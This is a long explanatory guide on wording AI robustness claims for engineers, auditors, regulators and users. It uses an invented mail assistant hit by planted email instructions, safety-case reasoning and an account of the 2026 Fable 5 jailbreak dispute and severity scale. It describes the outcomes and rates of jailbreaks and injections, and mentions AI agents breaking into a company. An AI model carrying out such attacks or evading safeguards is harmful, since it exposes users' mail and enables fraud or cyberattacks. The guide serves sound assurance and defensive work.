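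Anthropic's September card contains attack success rates and no working attacks, but it reveals that the successful coding attacks came through the older model. Engineers can use this to decide where to look for problems, but attackers can also learn from it that a request which triggers the cybersecurity classifier may reach a weaker model. Publishing it still seems right, because engineers would otherwise misread the coding results, and an attacker would still have to write an injection that worked and got past the probes.

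For most products, the developer can publish the kinds of failure, their rates and the number of tries. These help an engineer decide where to put protection, and they save an attacker little work. The text of successful attacks and the rules of a filter are more useful to an attacker, so the developer could share them privately with engineers building on the system. But outsiders then can't check the claim as thoroughly, and a company can cite security to hide an embarrassing result. The developer can ask whether a detail would make an attack easier or only make the product look worse. The 30 broken scenarios only make the mail assistant look worse, so they belong in the card.

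### The mail assistant's card

The version for engineers gives the kinds of failure, which the full claim left out. The split between them is invented.

> We tested mail assistant 2.3 in October 2026, with its outgoing-mail filter on and no added tools. Of 1,000 known attacks, tried once each, 12 succeeded (1.2%, 95% interval 0.7% to 2.1%). Paid outside red-teamers, allowed up to 20 adaptive tries per scenario, broke 30 of 100 scenarios (30%, 95% interval 22% to 40%). The assistant disclosed private mail in 19 of these and agreed to fraudulent requests in 11. It also refused 8 of 400 harmless requests (2%, 95% interval 1% to 4%). We did not test attackers who knew the filter's design. If you change the model, system prompt, tools or filter, or fine-tune the model, these results will no longer apply and you will need to retest. We suggest requiring approval for messages to new addresses, but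 have not tested this.

The last sentence separates the advice from the evidence. Approval may work well for a customer who sends three messages a day but badly for one who sends eighty and clicks "yes" without reading. The engineer knows her customers better than the developer does and can run that test herself.

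## Writing the claim for auditors

The engineer's card reports test results, and the engineer works out what they mean for her own product. An auditor has to judge whether those results support the developer's claim about the mail assistant, so the auditor needs the raw evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the claim, with the weak points marked. Safety-critical industries have long used a document called a safety case for this purpose.

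### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work through part of a safety case for an advanced AI model, and the same steps suit a small product.

The developer starts with a top claim that evidence could disprove. "The mail assistant is secure" is too vague. A better claim is "With its outgoing-mail filter on, version 2.3 follows at most 2.1% of the instructions planted in mass-mailed emails", where 2.1% is the upper end of the fixed test's interval. This covers only part of the assistant's safety. A full safety case would also need an argument that 2.1% is acceptable, given the harm one successful email can do, and a separate branch for someone who keeps attacking a particular customer.

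Next, the developer breaks the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it. Developers can easily leave out a condition at this step. In an invented example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer claims it could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The sub-claims give a time for each activity, but the times add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the last one ends, so the developer has to state that condition too. For a robustness claim, people most easily forget the condition that the attacks in the test resemble those in use.

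Each sub-claim then gets its evidence and the doubts that could defeat it, which safety engineers call defeaters. A defeater can be evidence that the sub-claim is false, a reason to distrust the evidence for it, or a reason to think that sound evidence doesn't support it. The mail assistant's case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The assistant obeys at most 2.1% of the instructions in public attacks | 12 successes in 1,000 emails | Many of the emails may be variations on a few templates |
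| B. Mass-mailed attacks work no better than the public ones | None | Red-teamers broke 30 of 100 scenarios with new attacks, and someone could mass-mail an attack like theirs |
| C. The developer counted the successes correctly | An employee confirmed all 12 and read a sample of the failures | The rest of the apparent failures may include some successes |
| D. Customers run the same system that the testers attacked | Version number and filter settings | If another company supplies the model, it may have changed the model since October |

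Someone who read only the two test results could easily miss that sub-claim B has no evidence. In Barrett and colleagues' method, an unresolved doubt about a sub-claim leaves that sub-claim, and every claim that depends on it, unsupported. The mail assistant's top claim is therefore unsupported for now. The developer could collect evidence for B, perhaps by running the assistant on hostile emails that customers have recently reported.

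The developer could also claim less. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how this happened at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software in its main protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, and the regulators licensed the reactor on that basis. Later testing supported the lower claim. The mail assistant's developer could similarly limit the top claim to public attacks, which would remove the need for sub-claim B but make the claim less useful to a buyer.

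The people who write a safety case want it to succeed, which makes it hard for them to find its defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend challenges from within the team, then from colleagues who didn't work on the case, and finally from outsiders. They mention that external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Challengers are biased too, but Barrett and colleagues expect the opposing biases to largely correct each other, as those of opposing lawyers do in court. That seems plausible only if both sides can see the same evidence.

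Even a thorough search for defeaters can miss a danger that the top claim doesn't cover. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) lists addressing the wrong risks as one of three main ways AI assurance can fail. An auditor could approve every row of the table and still not know how often the assistant sends a confidential reply to the wrong person when nobody is attacking it.

### Two kinds of doubt

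The fixed test's interval accounts only for chance in the sample, not for doubt about whether the argument holds. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a system that handles 4,602 test demands without failing. This supports 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the test demands are representative of real ones and that the testers notice every failure. A longer test would raise the 99% but wouldn't make either condition more likely to hold, so someone still has to judge how likely they are.

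Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show how to combine the two kinds of doubt. Suppose an auditor has read the safety case and is 90% confident that the true rate is below 2.1%. Call the claimed rate y and the doubt x, so that y is 2.1% and x is 10%. The auditor hasn't said what the rate might be if the claim is wrong, so the calculation assumes the worst. With probability 1 − x the rate is exactly y, and with probability x every attack succeeds. The expected rate is then:

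(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the mail assistant, this upper bound is 11.9%. An auditor with these beliefs can't consistently give the next hostile email a higher chance of success, but nothing in the safety case so far justifies assuming a lower one. The bound is not a forecast that 11.9% of hostile emails will succeed.

The table shows how the ceiling responds to changes in the evidence:

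| Change | Claimed rate (y) | Doubt (x) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Ten times as many emails, with 1.2% succeeding again | 1.4% | 10% | 11.3% |
| Half the doubt | 2.1% | 5% | 7.0% |
| Three times the doubt | 2.1% | 30% | 31.5% |

Doubt about the argument has the largest effect on the ceiling because the ceiling can never be lower than x. Testing another 9,000 emails would lower the ceiling by about half a percentage point, while evidence that halved the doubt would lower it by about five points. A developer with money for more testing should therefore spend it on sub-claim B before repeating the fixed test on a larger scale.

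### Where the 10% comes from

The 10% in this example is invented. In practice it would be a judgement, and experts can differ widely. When Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to assess the same safety system, three gave it a very high failure rate, while the others had much more confidence in it.

An auditor can try to calculate the figure from the parts of the argument. Barrett and colleagues did this for a seven-component fragment of a safety case. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the confidences or added the doubts. They thought that level would be very hard to reach for judgements about uncertain future events, and a whole safety case has far more than seven components. If the mail assistant's auditor adds the doubts about the four sub-claims, a total of 10% allows an average of 2.5% each. Anyone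 who takes the adaptive test seriously will probably have more doubt than that about B alone, so 10% is lenient.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed these two calculations, no longer recommend either for general use (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025), because both treat every additional sub-claim as one more thing that could be wrong. But sometimes a developer adds a sub-claim to provide a second, different line of evidence for the same conclusion, and this should increase confidence. Their new method calculates confidence differently depending on how the sub-claims relate to each other. The mail assistant's sub-claims all have to be true, so adding up the doubts is still a reasonable check.

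Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby give one historical example of the risk in verbal estimates and one of the risk in numerical ones. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold. For the mail assistant, the calculation is more useful for showing which doubt to work on than for the 12% itself.

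### Is the ceiling too pessimistic?

A flaw in the safety case wouldn't make the assistant obey every hostile email, though the calculation assumes it would. Bishop and colleagues themselves call the ceiling too conservative for practical use when it depends only on an expert's prior beliefs. Later work suggests two ways to lower the ceiling.

The first is a fallback claim. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) defines the worst case as the highest rate that the assessor considers believable, which may be well below 100%. The auditor shouldn't accept 40%, the upper end of the adaptive test's interval, as the worst case, although the ceiling would fall to about 6% if the rate were certain never to exceed it. An attacker could develop an email by trial and error and then mass-mail only the version that worked. In Jain and colleagues' replays,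 attacks that had worked once usually worked again on the same model.

The other way is to count failure-free use. The 2011 paper gives a formula for how the ceiling falls as a system handles real demands without failing. For the mail assistant, the ceiling is about 2.5% after ten failed attacks in a row and 2.2% after fifty. The formula requires the same two conditions as the 4,602 test demands. Attackers keep inventing new emails, so fifty old ones may not be representative of next year's. If the assistant forwards someone's private messages, the customer may never notice, and the developer would count a successful attack as a failed one.

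### Why careful analyses prove wrong

The mathematics comes from researchers who study aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems where a failure can kill many people. The claimed probabilities in these industries are so small that a little doubt about the argument behind them greatly increases the estimated risk. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner types have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger who boards a new type, knowing nothing else about it, accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. This is 10,000 times the certified figure, and certifying the good types to a higher standard would hardly reduce the passenger's risk.

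Strigini says that the intensive, expensive analyses behind such claims are "so often wrong". He accepts that compromises and regulatory capture may occur but doesn't think they are the main explanation, because even the best people can't be completely certain of an argument this demanding. The 2024 paper suggests that analysts may rely on a wrong assumption, overlook a hazard or make a mistake in the argument. Testing before deployment can't reliably reveal the error, because nobody can run enough tests to measure such a small probability. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent case in which accidents disproved a claim that had passed a complex approval process.

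These researchers give no figure for how often such claims fail. Strigini's 10% is only an illustration, and the 2024 paper calls for companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. It adds that mistaken claims don't usually seem to be very dangerously wrong, and Strigini points out that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. The evidence therefore supports some doubt about every safety case, but it doesn't show how much doubt is warranted.

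The mail assistant's claimed rate, unlike an airliner's, is high enough to test directly, so the ceiling is only about six times that rate. But attackers can study the assistant's safety case and look for gaps, a problem aircraft engineers don't usually face with hazards such as weather.

### What the developer hands over

Owotogbe and colleagues compiled 44 requirements for robustness audits. They drew 43 from a review of 74 studies and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them, and 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. Only about 8% of the people they invited responded, and nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits, so an auditor should treat them as a useful checklist and not as an established standard. For the mail assistant, the main ones would translate into this list:

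| What the requirements cover | What the developer hands over |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | The safety case, with the criterion for passing and the attacks that it leaves out |
| Test data and its history | All 1,000 emails and 100 scenarios, with their sources and any shared templates |
| Logs and internal results | Complete logs of both tests, and the results of any tests that the developer didn't publish |
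| System and deployment | The model's identifier, system prompt, tools and filter settings |
| Outside suppliers | A list of the components that other companies control, and any notices of changes |
| Independence | Who chose and paid the red-teamers and the auditor, and whether any of them helped to build the assistant |
| Trade-offs | The 400 harmless requests and the 8 refusals, with results from before and after the filter was added |
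| Changes since the test | A dated list, so that the auditor can decide what needs testing again |

Owotogbe and colleagues added the requirement about suppliers to their original list after two survey respondents raised the problem. Under it, auditors must state how limited access to outside components restricts their conclusions. This matters for any product that runs on another company's model, because the product's developer may be willing to give the auditor full access and still be unable to show them the model.

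### When access is partial

Owotogbe and colleagues want the access policy for an audit to specify what the auditor can and can't inspect, for how long, and how the restrictions limit the conclusions. If privacy or security prevents access to something, the policy should also name any permitted alternative source. An auditor of the mail assistant might then write:

> We read the logs of both tests and sent the assistant 200 emails of our own over three days. The developer did not show us the filter's rules, and we could not inspect the model, which another company supplies. The logs support the reported counts. We cannot say whether an attacker who knew the filter's rules would do better, or whether the model has changed since October. We reach no conclusion on the claim about mass-mailed attacks.

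The last sentence prevents the developer from advertising the whole claim as "independently audited" when the auditor has confirmed only the counts. "We found no evidence against the claim" would also be true, but many readers would take it as an endorsement.

Evaluators also need to talk to the people who know the system. This kind of contact was part of a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated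 with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at the company Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI didn't give a more specific reason, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A developer and an evaluator can make such disputes less likely by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, on what employees may disclose and to whom. If employees needed permission for each answer, the auditor's report should mention it, because people who fear for their jobs may leave out the information the auditor needs most.

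### The mail assistant's version for auditors

> We ask you to assess the claim that mail assistant 2.3, with its outgoing-mail filter on, obeys at most 2.1% of the instructions planted in mass-mailed emails. We do not yet consider this claim supported, because we have no evidence for sub-claim B. **Sub-claim A** is that the assistant obeys at most 2.1% of the instructions in public attacks. In October 2026 our staff sent 1,000 such emails once each, and 12 succeeded (1.2%, 95% interval 0.7% to 2.1%). The true uncertainty is larger if many of the emails share a template. **Sub-claim B** is that mass-mailed attacks work no better than public ones. Paid outside red-teamers, who did not know the filter's design, had up to 20 adaptive tries at each of 100 scenarios and broke 30 (30%, 95% interval 22% to 40%). Someone could mass-mail an attack developed this way. **Sub-claim C** is that we counted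 the successes correctly. An automatic check read the mailbox log, and an employee confirmed every success but read only a sample of the failures. **Sub-claim D** is that customers run the system we tested. Any change to the model, system prompt, tools or filter would defeat this sub-claim. With the same settings, the assistant refused 8 of 400 harmless requests (2%, 95% interval 1% to 4%). In our judgement, there is at least a 10% chance that the true rate of obeying planted instructions exceeds 2.1%. If that chance is exactly 10%, the expected rate could be as high as 12%. We enclose the emails, scenarios, complete logs and filter rules, and a list of the tests we have not published.

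The developer may be reluctant to say in the document that its claim is unsupported. But an auditor with access to the logs would find the gap at B anyway, and then have reason to wonder what else the developer had left out.

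## Writing the claim for regulators

A small regulator's office usually can't rerun a developer's tests, so it depends heavily on how the developer words the claim. An official may have to act on that claim within days, while an auditor can spend weeks on the evidence, and the official often has no colleague who has tested a model. According to Stanford University's AI Index, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took government jobs in 2022. Article 70 of the EU's AI Act obliges member states to give their authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, but that doesn't guarantee that qualified people will apply. Outsiders can do some of the reading. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compares that card with at least six others to judge how transparent and verifiable it is.

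### What an official needs to know

The developer should start with the decision the evidence informs. A 1.2% failure rate might be acceptable for putting the mail assistant on the market, but far too high for letting it send messages from a hospital's account unsupervised.

The official also needs to know the worst credible failure, which an average can hide. Suppose the assistant has 40,000 customers and an attacker sends them all the same email, similar to those in the fixed test. At 1.2%, the expected number of compromised mailboxes is 480. But the developer tested 1,000 different emails once each, so 1.2% is the share of emails that worked, not the share of mailboxes that a given email would compromise. If an email that works in one mailbox works in all of them, about 99 in 100 such mailings would compromise nobody, the other one would compromise all 40,000, and none would compromise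 the 480 that an official might have prepared for.

Some failures will occur even if the product works as well as the developer hopes. The developer should say so in advance, or the first failure will look like a broken promise. But a developer could use a general warning to excuse anything, so it also has to say what would change its conclusion, preferably as a condition an outsider can check.

### The launch of Fable 5

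Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic opened its launch post by describing Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to the model, was more careful and described safeguards "designed to make it safe for broader use" (AWS, 2026), a claim about their purpose.

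The launch post also said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that Anthropic thought universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to prevent completely. Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a brief test. It aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

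The body of the post doesn't mention narrow jailbreaks. It comes closest in a caption to an internal test, which says that Anthropic had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on "more complex and realistic tasks". A careful reader might infer that some had succeeded on simple tasks.

Anthropic gave more detail in the system card, published the same day. It distinguished universal jailbreaks from those that work on one task, and wrote that it didn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust but did expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. The card also included AISI's interim findings. Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to take several steps of an attack, but not to complete a long one reliably.

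The launch post left out that jailbreak. It did report that Fable 5 complied with none of another tester's single harmful requests, even when the tester applied 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Readers therefore learned that known techniques had failed, but not that experts had succeeded within hours with a new one.

### The suspension

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

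The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance, and said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. It had received only verbal evidence, and considered the reported jailbreak too minor to justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that applying that standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

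The company added that it had "stated this clearly" at launch. That is true of universal jailbreaks, but a reader would have needed the system card for narrow ones.

The thousands of hours also provide little evidence about narrow jailbreaks, since AISI needed only a few hours to make one. Anthropic also wrote that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced only benign responses or minor findings. It may have meant those disclosed after the launch, or may have judged that AISI's results gave attackers nothing new. But an official who had just read about AISI's results in the card would have had good reason to ask for an explanation.

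David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side the next day in a post on X, which thezvi reproduces in full. Sacks presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it isn't an official finding. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks described Fable as Mythos with guardrails, so a failure of the guardrails would expose Mythos's abilities to people who shouldn't have them. Anthropic had called for regulation of Mythos, and in his view it had to repair any vulnerability, "big or small". He said the government had acted reluctantly and would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem.

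Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the refusal in its statement or its later account of the episode. The government may have had other concerns. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the news outlet Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when the two discussed the jailbreak.

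Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories by that Sunday evening and summarised their main argument as that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. In the letter, quoted by SC Media, they called such models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They also asked for future AI rules to go through a democratic rule-making process, and for enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate", Defense One (2026) reported.

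One signatory, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, had examined the jailbreak. Kahn (2026) reports that she found it easy to carry out but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Several signatories run security companies that would benefit from access to the model, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about how they weigh the benefits against the risk.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The post now described the safeguards as making Fable 5 "safer for general use", a comparison easier to defend than "safe".

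The 99% figure covers one known technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop. The post doesn't give the number of trials, and the rate doesn't show how the classifier handles variations on that technique or new techniques. The post also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but an official can't tell from that description what CAISI measured.

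### How serious was it?

Anthropic's best evidence is that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities when it gave them the same problems. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the Amazon researchers could have got the same help from other models as they got from Fable 5.

The comparison shows what the researchers obtained, but not everything they could have obtained. An official might accept all of Anthropic's results and still worry that the same method would unlock something worse if pushed further. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a summary of a WIRED article, says the National Security Agency concluded that someone could disable Fable 5's guardrails and reach restricted abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. This would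 contradict Anthropic's account. However, the report is third-hand and includes no test results, while Anthropic named the models it had compared.

The government had some reason for caution. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and earns money from selling Fable 5, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate a flaw. Officials also had Anthropic's own warning that the model could cause serious damage without its safeguards. With so little known about how far the jailbreak reached, there was a case for a short pause to check. The order is harder to defend because it arrived without details of the concern and took more than two weeks to resolve.

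On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this jailbreak was minor.

### Would other wording have helped?

Sacks's argument moves directly from "the guardrails failed" to "Mythos is exposed". That would be true of a universal jailbreak, but a narrow one exposes only a small part of what Mythos can do. The launch post gave him no help with the distinction, since universal jailbreaks were the only kind it discussed. A sentence or two could have filled the gap:

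> Testers have found jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to answer some forbidden questions, and we expect people to find more. We will fix them in order of severity, and we will suspend the model if a jailbreak gives the public abilities that no other available model has.

If the launch post had included this, Amazon's report would have looked like an expected event, and the argument could have started with whether the report met the condition for suspension. Anthropic would also have found it harder to refuse a repair, if it did refuse one.

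The two sides also disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix every vulnerability, however small, while Anthropic considered some too harmless to justify a recall. thezvi asked whether the government wanted Anthropic to fix one jailbreak or to guarantee that there would never be another, which nobody could do. According to AInauten's summary, officials demanded guardrails that were impossible to bypass. The government eventually released a model that Anthropic still said people would jailbreak, so officials either dropped that demand or never really made it.

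Personal relations may have mattered too. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough to stop officials feeling dismissed. That would be evidence that the launch post's wording was not the main cause, though the reply's wording might still have been. Calling a jailbreak minor may be accurate and still sound dismissive to someone who has just reported it as a national security problem.

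Better wording would probably have made the dispute shorter and clearer. It probably would not have prevented the dispute, because the government had worked with Anthropic on testing before the launch and could have read about AISI's jailbreak in the card. The controls stayed in place after Anthropic's explanations and were lifted after its repair.

### A scale for severity

Anthropic then drafted a scale with several partners, including Amazon, so that developers and governments could describe a jailbreak's severity in the same terms. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions to get the level. CNAS had proposed its own four questions while Fable 5 was still offline, and they overlap only in part:

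| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what it unlocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Not a separate question |
| How easily can others get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long tasks, or only single exchanges? | Not a separate question | Depth |

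Anthropic's draft defines capability gain as how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. If it takes them no further, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. On Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, the jailbreak would be CJS-0, and Moussouris's finding that it was easy would make no difference. If the NSA's reported conclusion is right, the score would be much higher. The scale can't settle that disagreement, but it replaces an argument about the word "serious" with a question that someone could test.

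The same behaviour can score lower over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tools could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. That makes sense as a measure of added risk, but a regulator who cares about total risk may object that a dangerous ability is still dangerous when several companies sell it.

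The scale lets reviewers raise the level given by the four scores but not lower it, which guards against pressure to reduce a grade. Reviewers can still disagree about the scores, and the draft lets developers grade their own products. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process that reproduces each reported jailbreak, tries variations on it and tests it on other companies' models. This would also help with the shortage of experts, because one well-staffed team could do the work for many officials.

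The framework was an early draft, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was not among the first partners. By September, Anthropic was using the four questions in its own reporting. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. This "none found" claim covers only the top level. It could be true however many jailbreaks there were at CJS-3, so an official should ask for the number found at each level.

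A scale for jailbreaks also does not cover harm that needs no jailbreak. According to the same card, testers from Trajectory Labs obtained working exploits in four sessions by combining material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a weaker model. Anthropic judged that its policy allowed the individual requests, and expects that less capable models could have produced comparable material.

The policy had changed by September. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards had often blocked, so much of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June may have been permitted by then. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, but it isn't independent evidence for that view, because Anthropic wrote both policies.

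### What the law requires

These are the main current provisions on what developers must tell regulators, or the public, about robustness and safety:

| Provision | Who has to comply | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13(3)(b) | Providers of high-risk systems | Instructions that give the tested and expected level of robustness, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it | 2 December 2027 for most systems |
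| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The same | An appropriate level of robustness, and resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses | The same |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter, Commitment 7 | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | A report to the EU's AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards, and why the remaining risk is acceptable | Underlying legal duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
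| California's SB 53, section 22757.12(e) | Developers of frontier models | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | 1 January 2026 |

Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone this to December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Under that timetable, neither article is in force for high-risk systems yet.

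An ordinary mail assistant probably isn't a high-risk system unless a customer uses it for something like sorting job applications, but both articles are still useful models for a claim. Article 13 requires providers to state both the level of robustness they have tested and the level people can expect. For the mail assistant, the fixed test gives the tested level, but the 30 broken scenarios show why 1.2% shouldn't be presented as the expected level. The article's "foreseeable circumstances" would surely include an attacker who tries more than once. Article 15 names several kinds of attack but sets no maximum success rate.

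The code of practice is voluntary, though companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Its Measure 7.2 comes closest to what an official needs. Signatories must justify accepting the remaining risk, describe their safety margins, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.3, they must also describe the limitations of their safeguards. If a jailbreak seriously undermines the justification, the signatory must update its report. The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but a jailbreak that has harmed nobody wouldn't normally count as a serious incident.

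SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including some cyberattacks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

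The phrase "safe for general use" probably wouldn't violate it, because the launch post described limits and the card published the same day included AISI's jailbreak. The answer would be less clear if Anthropic had left AISI's findings out of both documents. A statement can be "misleading" even if every word is true, so developers shouldn't rely on a long technical document to correct the impression that a short one gives.

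The mail assistant's developer is too small to be covered by SB 53, and a leaked mailbox falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. Ordinary consumer protection law would still apply to the slogan. In the EU, Article 99(5) of the AI Act allows fines for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A developer who answered an authority's question about attack tests with only the 1.2% figure would risk a fine for incomplete information.

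### The mail assistant's version for regulators

The 40,000 customers, the reporting deadline and the thresholds are invented. The developer has to choose thresholds it can monitor, because a promise to act on attacks it can't detect would be worthless.

> You are deciding whether mail assistant 2.3 may send email without the customer's approval. Our evidence does not support allowing this for messages to new addresses. We tested the assistant in October 2026 with its outgoing-mail filter on. Of 1,000 known attacks, sent once each, 12 succeeded (1.2%, 95% interval 0.7% to 2.1%). Outside red-teamers we paid had up to 20 tries at each of 100 scenarios and succeeded in 30 (30%, 95% interval 22% to 40%). They did not know how the filter works, and someone who did might succeed more often. The assistant also refused 8 of 400 harmless requests (2%, 95% interval 1% to 4%). The worst failure we consider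 credible is an attacker developing an email that works and sending it to all 40,000 customers. It could disclose private mail from most of their accounts before we stopped it. We do not know how likely this is, and we have no evidence that new mass-mailed attacks would fail as often as the known ones did. Even if the assistant performs as well as it did in our tests, some hostile emails will succeed, and a person who keeps attacking one customer will sometimes succeed. We will report the number of confirmed cases to you every month. If the same attack succeeds in more than ten accounts, or if anyone publishes a method that reliably defeats the filter, we will turn off sending without approval for all customers and tell you within 24 hours. If we change the model, system prompt, tools or filter, these results will no longer apply, and we will send you new ones before the release.

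## Writing the claim for users

Unlike a regulator, who has to consider all 40,000 mailboxes, a customer needs to know what could go wrong in his own, how likely that is in ordinary use, and what he can do about it. He probably won't look for this information, so most of what he learns about the assistant's safety will come from its advertising.

### A year of ordinary use

The harms are the easy part of the claim to explain. In the adaptive test, the assistant disclosed private mail or agreed to fraudulent requests, and a customer can understand both without knowing what a prompt injection is.

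The rate is harder to explain, because 12 in 1,000 is the rate per hostile email and the customer is thinking about his risk over a year. The formula for repeated attempts gives a 6% chance that the assistant obeys at least one of five hostile emails, and a 45% chance for fifty. The customer can't tell which is closer to his own case, because the instructions are hidden, so he should see both figures, each with its number of emails. A range of "between 6% and 45%" would look like uncertainty about a single risk.

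He also needs something to do. Suppose the assistant has a setting that holds every outgoing message until the customer approves it. All the failures in the adaptive test involved sending a message, so a careful reader could in principle stop any of them. The benefit depends on how many he actually stops:

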